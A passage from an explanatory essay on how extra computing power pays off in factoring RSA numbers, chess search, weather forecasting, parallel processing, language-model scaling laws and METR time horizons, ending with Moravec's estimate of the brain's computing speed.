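| September 2026 | RSA-260 | 260 | 862 | 280 million |
| September 2026 | RSA-896 | 270 | 896 | 720 million |

The formula leaves out several smaller terms, so the column is only a rough guide. For numbers of similar size, though, it agrees well with experience. The formula predicts that RSA-260 takes 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, told Scientific American to expect roughly three times as much.

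Factoring RSA-250 took 2,700 years of processor-core time, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 with about 4,900 days of GPU time, worth some $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Both factorizations used the number field sieve. AI agents helped Lu adapt existing software to GPUs, which he estimates made the sieving about ten times cheaper. Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that he had factored a 270-digit number with Anthropic's model Claude.

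In a test at Paderborn University that used the same hardware and program throughout, adding digits to a number greatly increased the computing time needed to factor it. According to *cuda-mpqs*, an H100 chip can factor RSA-100 in 51 seconds, while RSA-155 took about 700 chip-hours. The 55 extra digits multiplied the computing time by 49,000, or by about seven for every ten digits. The program uses the quadratic sieve, an older method whose computing time rises more steeply than that of the number field sieve.

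By the number field sieve's formula, a trillionfold increase in computing power would extend the record from 100 digits to about 355. A trillion times the computing used to factor RSA-896 would be more than enough to factor the 617-digit numbers commonly used for encryption today. *Is RSA broken?*, an anonymous tracking site, applies the formula and finds that factoring a 617-digit number would take 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. *New RSA number factored* uses a different estimate of security and finds that it would take roughly ten billion times as much work as RSA-260.

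The number of steps depends on the method, and nobody has proved that factoring has to take so many. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI company had found a way to factor numbers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. No company had confirmed this by early December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces some of the excitement to papers from Google. Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the security company Ledger, said those papers only proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, how many steps the existing number field sieve takes. If a method existed that could factor an *n*-digit number in *n*³ steps, a trillionfold increase in computing power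 would let it handle ten thousand times as many digits, instead of about 3.5 times as many.

### Looking further ahead in chess

A chess program that looks ahead has to consider its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. Thompson and colleagues illustrate how quickly the work grows by assuming ten possible moves at every turn. Looking four plies (half-moves) ahead then means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so four plies would lead to 1.5 million positions.

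Most of these positions can't affect the program's choice. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining a second. If the opponent's first reply to the second move wins a knight, the program can reject that move without checking the other replies, because they can't make the move any better. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, leads to the same choice as a full search.

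Pruning works best when the program examines the strongest moves first. With *b* legal moves at each turn and a depth of *d* plies, the number of positions then falls from *b*^*d* to about 2 × *b*^(*d*/2). For 35 moves and four plies, that means about 2,450 positions instead of 1.5 million. Each further ply multiplies the cost by √35, or about six, so a trillionfold increase buys

12 / log₁₀ 6 ≈ 15 more plies.

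Without pruning it would buy about eight.

Chess ratings rose by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in computing partly because search depth grows with the logarithm of computing power. If each extra ply adds about the same number of rating points, the rating also grows logarithmically. This explanation is only approximate, because Heinz found that later plies add fewer points.

Modern engines save more work by doing little analysis of moves that look bad. Searching one ply deeper can then take only about twice the computation, in which case a trillionfold increase adds around 40 plies. But the engine may miss a strong move that looks bad at first, such as a queen sacrifice.

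Go is harder to search than chess. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. With some 250 legal moves in a typical Go position, even ideal pruning would leave about 16 per ply, so a trillionfold increase in computing power would let a program search only ten plies deeper. AlphaGo reduced the problem by using neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions without playing every line to the end.

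### Finer grids and growing errors in weather forecasts

A more detailed weather model needs both more grid cells and more time steps. Halving the horizontal spacing of the grid quadruples the number of cells. It also requires time steps half as long, because the calculation can become unstable when a disturbance crosses more than about one cell in a single step. The amount of computation therefore rises at least eightfold, or sixteenfold if forecasters also halve the vertical spacing.

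A trillionfold increase in computing power could thus make the grid 10,000 times finer horizontally, or 1,000 times finer in all three dimensions. Cells 100 kilometres wide would shrink to 10 or 100 metres. In practice, grids have become only about 80 times finer, going from a spacing of about 700 kilometres in the first computer forecasts, in 1950, to about 9 kilometres in the European Centre's global model today. This refinement takes between about 500,000 and 40 million times as much computing. Forecasters have used most of the rest of their nearly trillionfold increase for larger areas, more detailed physics and repeated forecasts from slightly different starting conditions.

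A finer grid also can't correct a wrong starting point. Small errors in the initial state of the atmosphere grow roughly exponentially, so if they double every *T* days, a forecast remains useful for

*T* × log₂ (largest tolerable error / initial error) days.

Suppose the initial temperature error is 0.5°C, it doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 4°C. The forecast then lasts six days. Halving the initial error extends it to eight days, and halving it again extends it to ten. Each reduction of the error by the same factor adds the same amount of time.

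In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small-scale errors, such as those in individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. Once errors are very small, each further halving may therefore extend the forecast by less than the one before. If successive halvings added two days, then one day, then half a day, and so on, the total gain could never exceed four days. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for detailed day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

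Computing power also improves a forecast's starting point, because weather services use it to combine millions of observations into one estimate of the atmosphere. But it can't replace a missing measurement over the Pacific. The benefits of extra computing and extra observations partly depend on each other, so a weather service that buys only faster computers will eventually gain little from them.

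### Work that processors can't share

So far the calculations have assumed that a program can use all the computing power available. As most of the growth since the Cray-1 came from doing more operations at once, this is true only if processors can divide the work. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out how much a small indivisible part matters. If a fraction *s* of the work has to be done in sequence and *N* processors share the rest equally, the speed-up is

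1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

| Processors | 10% in sequence | 1% in sequence | 0.001% in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 100 | 9.2× | 50× | 99.9× |
| 1,000 | 9.9× | 91× | 990× |
| 1 million | 10× | 99.99× | 91,000× |

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and one of those hours is work that can't be sped up. Adding processors shortens the other 99 hours, but the job will always take at least an hour, so it can never run more than 100 times as fast. On LineShine, which has 13.8 million cores, a job with just one part in 13.8 million of its work sequential would run at half the speed of a job that could be divided completely among the cores.

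Supercomputers with millions of cores can be useful despite Amdahl's law, for a reason John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories explained in 1988. People usually buy a larger machine to solve a larger problem, and the share of the work that must be done sequentially often shrinks as the problem grows. In LINPACK, for example, the arithmetic grows faster than the table of coefficients. Amdahl's law is a much tighter constraint when people want to solve a problem of the same size faster.

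Weather forecasting falls between the problems that extra computing power helps most and those it helps least. Halving the horizontal spacing of the forecast grid quadruples the number of cells and doubles the number of time steps. Four times as many processors can handle the extra cells, but they can't start the next time step until they have finished the current one. The forecast then takes twice as long unless each processor gets faster or handles fewer cells, and clock speeds have contributed little since the mid-2000s.

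In chess, pruning makes it hard to split the search efficiently across processors. A single processor uses the results from one move to skip much of the work on the next. Processors that examine both moves at the same time don't have those results yet, so they evaluate some positions that a single processor would have skipped.

Factoring is easier to divide among machines. Tens of thousands of machines worked on RSA-250, and most did not need to wait for each other during the sieving. But the final stages are harder to divide. Paderborn's team used 64 chips to sieve RSA-155 and only one for the rest of the work.

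### Do steep costs limit what AI can achieve?

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argues against a sudden explosion of machine intelligence on the grounds that the computation a problem needs can grow much faster than the problem itself. Computing power per dollar has grown by trillions of times since chemists began simulating molecules in the 1950s, he writes, yet the simulations are still hard. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the computation needed grows with the square of the problem's size. If designing intelligence scales similarly, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could only design a successor about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the machine itself.

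Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that such a machine could easily copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent. Naam's model also holds the amount of computing fixed, although a capable machine might obtain more. The 70% figure depends on a unit of intelligence that nobody has defined.

Gwern argues more broadly that steep computing requirements in theory often matter little in practice. Much of computational complexity theory, the study of how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with its size, concerns exact answers in the worst case. The travelling-salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. If a program checks every route, a trillionfold increase in computing power raises the limit only from 20 cities to 28. Yet researchers have found the exact shortest route for a problem with 85,900 cities, because real maps have structure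 that lets a program rule out most routes without checking them.

Logic problems can be surprisingly easy too. Gwern cites a satellite-planning problem with almost 20 million true-or-false variables that a solver finished in 14.5 seconds without undoing a single choice. But some real mixed-integer problems still force solvers to search through huge numbers of cases. Factoring is a clearer exception, because people generate RSA keys to have no structure that an attacker can exploit, and the average key of a given size is hard to factor, not just the worst one.

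Accepting an approximate answer can save even more work. Gwern notes that by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company. In factoring, though, a number that is only close to a prime factor is useless. For some other problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a social network who all know each other, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee.

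Gwern is right that complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as a tenfold speedup from better code. How much they help also depends on how fast the work grows with problem size *n*. A tenfold saving allows a problem ten times as large when the work grows with *n*, and about twice as large when it grows with *n*³. When the work doubles with each added unit, the same saving adds only about three units. Lu's tenfold saving on sieving would add roughly 20 digits at the current record size. Constant factors therefore help least with the problems Naam's argument is about.

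Avoiding a hard problem is often better than tackling it directly. This can achieve what no realistic increase in computing could, but only where circumstances offer a way round. Gwern points out that intelligence agencies rarely need to factor large numbers when they can steal keys, tamper with computers or exploit faulty software. A new attack on "textbook" RSA, a bare form of the system without the usual safeguards, takes a similar approach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, it reduces the work for a 2,048-bit key from 2^112 operations to 2^90, a factor of about 4 million. But the attacker first has to get the key's owner to process billions of chosen numbers, and 2^90 operations is still an enormous amount of work. The paper describing the attack has not yet been peer reviewed.

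Gwern's last argument is that a small advantage can decide who wins a contest. The example is a match between Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 and the chess engine Komodo at its 2016 rating of 3358. Komodo's expected score is 94%. Gwern treats this as its chance of winning each game and calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This ignores draws, but including them need not weaken the conclusion. If Komodo won 88% of the games and drew the rest, it would fail to win only about one match in 40,000.

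On the historical trend in chess, a lead of 476 points corresponds to more than 90 times as much computing. With 39% more computing than its rival, a program would lead by about 35 points and have an expected score of 55%. Ignoring draws, it would win 59% of five-game matches and 84% of 101-game matches. Small advantages therefore add up over a long enough contest, provided the rival doesn't match the increase in computing. Weather forecasting has no opponent, and having a slightly better model than another agency doesn't make the atmosphere easier to predict.

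Gwern does not claim that ability grows in proportion to computing. Gwern puts a fly at about 250,000 neurons and a mouse at 71 million, and finds it hard to argue that the mouse is 284 times smarter. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. The extra neurons probably brought diminishing returns, but humans have still transformed the planet in a way that cats have not.

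## How do language models gain from more computing power?

Language models get better at predicting text when they are trained with more computing power, but each tenfold increase brings only a small improvement. Yet the length of the tasks that models can complete has recently grown several-fold a year. The two trends are compatible, though better methods also contributed to the growth in task length.

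### Prediction loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text:

*L* = average of −ln(*p*).

A model that gives the right token a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that token. At 10% the loss is 2.3, at 50% it is 0.7, and at 100% it is zero. No model can reach an average loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words could follow "my favourite film is".

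Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on scale. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When developers divide training compute *C* as well as possible between a larger model and more text, the loss follows a power law:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

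Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. To halve the loss, computing has to grow by a factor *k* for which *k*^(−0.05) = ½. That gives

*k* = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1.05 million.

At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, frontier training compute takes between eight and nine years to grow a millionfold. A trillionfold increase would cut a language model's loss to about a quarter of its starting value.

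Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra computing power to train larger models. With ten times the computing power, they advised making the model about 5.5 times as large and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to very large models such as GPT-3.

### The Chinchilla correction

The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. The earlier experiments had used mostly small models and trained them all on the same schedule, which made shorter runs look less effective than they could have been.

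Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an older model trained with the same amount of computing, had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, where it led by more than 7 points.

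Their formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One shrinks as the model gets larger, and the other shrinks as the model is trained on more text.

The published values contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the paper made the fit worse. The corrected version is

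*L* = 1.817 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366.

Training takes about 6*ND* operations. With the best division of computing between size and text, both reducible terms fall at the same rate, as *C* to the power −αβ/(α + β), which comes to *C*^(−0.178). Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49 times as much computing. (The original values give 88.)

| | Total loss (Kaplan) | Reducible loss (Hoffmann, corrected) |
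|---|---|---|
| Fall from ten times the computing | 11% | 34% |
| Computing needed to halve it | 1 million times | 49 times |
| Share left after a trillionfold increase | 25% | 0.7% |

The figures of a million and 49 differ mostly because they are based on different definitions of error. Kaplan's formula has no lower limit on error, so it includes the natural unpredictability of language in the error that more computing could remove.

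The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Using 49 times as much computing power would lower the loss by 4%, to 1.90. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token would rise from 13.9% to 15.0%, and even a perfect model would reach only 16.2%. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether a model can write a working program.

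### How the formulas stand now

Hoffmann's formula is still a common starting point for dividing a training budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the rule is simple because α and β are nearly equal, so the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with scale. That number was about 20 for Chinchilla.

According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes the original data well, but its predictions of a larger model's loss get worse as the gap in computing between the small training runs and the large one widens. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. In one comparison, it cut the error in predicting larger models' loss to about a third, but barely helped with the most distant extrapolations. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*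 (2025) points out that nobody is sure why the loss follows a power law.

Developers also have a good reason to ignore the rule. It minimises the computing needed for training, but a smaller model needs less computing every time someone uses it. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same 15 trillion or so tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. With the computing it used for that version, Meta could have trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, the larger model would have had a loss of 1.97 instead of 2.02, but each token it produced would have taken about nine times as much computing.

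### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI scales its Capabilities Index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as Globaia explains. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards.

Frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, both before and after April 2024. The best score therefore rose by about 11 points for each tenfold increase in compute before that date, and about 21 points afterwards. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

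Families of models that differ mainly in size give a rough idea of how much training compute adds when methods stay the same. The table uses scores from Epoch AI. Within each family, the models were trained on about the same amount of text, so training compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

| Family | Parameters | Increase in computing | ECI | Points per tenfold increase |
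|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | 10× | 98 to 114 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 405 billion | 51× | 115 to 129 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5 to 32 billion | 64× | 87 to 119 | 18 |

All three are below the 21 points of the recent frontier trend. The gains also shrink as models grow. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 10 points to Llama 3.1's score, but going from 70 to 405 billion added only 3.5. These figures probably understate the gains from more computing power, because a developer would normally use part of it to train on more text. Many of the scores for small models are also uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

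### METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, has grown much more steeply. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on software tasks and fitting a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. The ECI scores in the table come from Epoch AI, and the time horizons come from METR, mostly as rounded in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

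| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times GPT-4's. METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year.

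From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the index rose by 29 points while the time horizon doubled 7.7 times, or once for every 3.7 points. A steady rise in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before comparing it with other measures, which makes it rise in a roughly straight line too.

Capability, measured by time horizon, kept pace with training compute. At fivefold a year, compute would have grown about 110-fold between those two models, and the horizon grew about 200-fold. This is the closest that language models come to supporting the popular inference, but three years of better methods also contributed to the gain, and the measurements have serious problems.

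The longest estimates are especially uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. When it enlarged the collection in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

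Equal ratios between time horizons may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could explain part of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and o1.

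METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Programs score the results, and the tasks rarely involve other people or scarce resources. METR acknowledges much of this and has found that models do worse on messier work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on the use of AI inside OpenAI. He finds that the length of real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

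In November 2026 METR published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The steep trend therefore applies best to work that a program can check.

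### Time horizon and training compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much of this growth comes directly from training compute. It assumes that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves as developers use more computing power for experiments. If the time horizon and computing power both grow at constant rates, they must be related by a power law.

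In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the time horizon grew roughly as *C*^0.45 with algorithms held fixed, where *C* is training compute. Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. At that rate, ten times as much compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much compute.

Over the same years, OpenAI's time horizon and its total research computing grew at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues' model can account for the difference. If efficiency grows almost as fast as experimental computing (they cite an exponent of 0.95), the two effects together give

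0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89,

which is close to strict proportion. On this view, about half the benefit of computing comes indirectly, through the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

The estimate that halving the growth of computing slows the growth of the horizon by 50% assumes that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress. In a version that includes researchers, the slowdown is about 45%. The direct evidence is also limited, since it comes from two families of models, and the gains seem to level off at the largest sizes. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this evidence decisive.

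### Small errors on long tasks

Simple arithmetic shows how shrinking gains on short tasks can go with fast growth in the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a task consists of *H* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is *p*^*H*. Setting this to one half gives the length that the model completes half the time:

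*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% allows tasks ten times as long, though the gain is less than one percentage point. For the length of task it can complete half the time to double from one step to two, four, eight and sixteen, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Progress seems to be running out on a chart of accuracy, but the error rate falls by nearly half with each doubling once it is small. The length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so if the error rate follows a power law, the length does too.

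Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, proposes a similar explanation for METR's results. He suggests that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need. If so, a model that completes 50% of tasks that take a person 16 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take about 5 hours and 99% of tasks that take 14 minutes.

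METR's data show that random slips can't explain all of GPT-5's failures. The model's horizon on the original tasks was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If its failures were purely random, it would have succeeded about half the time on each of these tasks. Some of the growth in horizons must therefore come from models learning to do things they previously could not do at all.

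### Sinha's experiments

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the argument with a simple task. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so the experiment measured only how long the model could continue without a mistake.

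All but the two smallest models in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were almost perfect on the first step. Larger models still kept going for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. Sinha and colleagues didn't fit a scaling law, because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. At a constant accuracy of 99%, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns, so accuracy must have fallen. To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. A language model learns to produce a likely continuation of the text before it, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

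Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, got worse when it contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned in writing before each answer were unaffected by past mistakes.

The team then gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the largest number of words the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column is calculated on the assumption that accuracy stays constant.

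| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Adding up numbers is very different from software engineering, and Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks offer several ways to reach a goal and chances to fix mistakes. But the experiment shows that a test with short questions can miss large differences between models.

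### Is scaling inefficient?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argues that scaling has been a huge success even though the laws that inspired it show extremely poor returns. His main example is that halving the loss takes a million times more computing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says developers have already halved it once. Halving it again would take another million-fold increase, and he doubts that a third halving is possible. He calls the law "a pretty bad scaling relationship", although it has held over many orders of magnitude.

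One reply is that the figure of a million is too high. By Hoffmann's corrected formula, halving the part of the loss that a model can remove takes 49 times the computing power, though three halvings in a row would still take about 120,000 times as much. Ord's example is also too optimistic in one respect, because by the same formula no amount of computing power could halve Chinchilla's total loss.

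Sinha and colleagues also reply that the loss measures a single step, while much of the economic value may lie in long tasks. Ord's own model of failures per minute supports this, since halving the failure rate doubles the length of the tasks a system can complete. However, the loss is a poor stand-in for that failure rate. If the two fell in proportion, ten times the computing power would make those tasks only about 1.5 times as long, compared with the 2.8 times that Whitfill and colleagues estimate.

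Computing also gets cheaper, with AI chips delivering about 1.5 times as much per dollar each year. If better methods also cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, a fixed budget buys about 4.5 times as much effective computing each year. At that rate, a 49-fold increase in effective computing would take less than three years without extra spending, and a million-fold increase about nine.

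These replies make a good case that scaling can be worth its cost, but they don't refute Ord's basic point, because on all these measures, equal improvements in the loss still require multiplying the amount of computing.

### Computing spent on answers

Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models use more computation on each answer. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations for each token it produces. A model of Chinchilla's size therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, 100 times as many as for an answer of 100 tokens. Training Chinchilla took about as much computation as 400 million of these longer answers.

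Language models can gain a lot from using more computing power to work through an answer. In Sinha's experiment, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn when it had to answer directly, while R1, a reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. On Epoch's index, R1 scored 139.7 and DeepSeek-V3 133.1. That difference of nearly 7 points is half of what Llama 3.1 gained from 51 times as much training compute. Part of R1's advantage comes from the extra training that taught it to reason, not just from its longer answers.

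How a model uses computing power also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that one long chain of reasoning helped far more than a majority vote over several separate attempts.

Models have also become better at answering without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this mode at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks. An earlier forecast based on the same tests was that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

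Ord objects to how companies present the gains from longer answers. Their charts often use a logarithmic scale for computing, so a straight line that looks like steady progress means that each further improvement takes several times as much computing as the last. He mentions an early version of OpenAI's o3 model working on a puzzle that his ten-year-old child could solve and that someone online would probably solve for less than $5.

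METR found a similar pattern when it compared spending on AI agents with spending on people, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Volunteers had already made the training of a small language model 33 times faster, and the task was to speed it up further. People needed about $2,500 of work for each additional 1% gain, though METR calls this figure very uncertain. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run. They were better value than people only up to a budget that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress.

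Some of the recent acceleration may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, used little computing power at first, so developers could expand it quickly. Once it takes up a sizable share of their budgets, it can grow only about as fast as those budgets.

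### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A model trained with less computing power can be much better than one trained with more. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. OpenAI has not disclosed either figure. According to Epoch, OpenAI gained more by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning than it would have from another very large initial training run.

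On the ECI, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. GPT-5 nano, the smallest and cheapest version of GPT-5, also beats GPT-4.5, with 141.1. Grok 4, from the largest known training run, scores 146.9, only one point more than GPT-5 mini. In Sinha's experiment, GPT-5 completed more than five times as many steps as Grok 4.

These cases show that the model with the most training compute isn't always the best. They don't show that training compute has stopped mattering, because the models also differ in their methods and in how much computing they use for each answer. Differences in computing per answer make even current models hard to compare. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one index in November 2026 at its maximum effort setting, but only tied with its rivals one setting lower.

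The price of a given level of performance has meanwhile kept falling. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI cut its price per token by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens for the same work.

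## Can AI progress be forecast from hardware growth?

For decades, people have tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when computers would match the brain's speed. Their hardware forecasts were fairly accurate, but computers reached the estimated speeds and human-level AI did not follow. Some also argue that hardware trends will eventually stop mattering, because machines that can design better machines would accelerate progress on their own.

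### Moravec's retina calculation

Nobody can run LINPACK on a brain, so Moravec looked for a part of it whose work a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which picks out edges and movement before sending the result to the brain. He estimated that it makes a million such detections ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each one, so matching the retina takes

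100 × 1 million × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that brain tissue does as much computing per cubic millimetre as the retina. Moravec puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, only a thousand times as many. Scaling by neurons instead of volume gives 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his estimate.

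Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue at about a thirtieth of that estimate, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with about one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent evidence for that efficiency. The check also depends on the chess software. If Stockfish needs only 68 MIPS to match Kasparov, as Hippke estimated, the same reasoning puts the brain at about 2,000 MIPS.

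Moravec expected the supercomputers of about 2008 to be more than powerful enough for humanlike performance, but doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do what a person can do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once the hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

### Bostrom's and Kurzweil's dates

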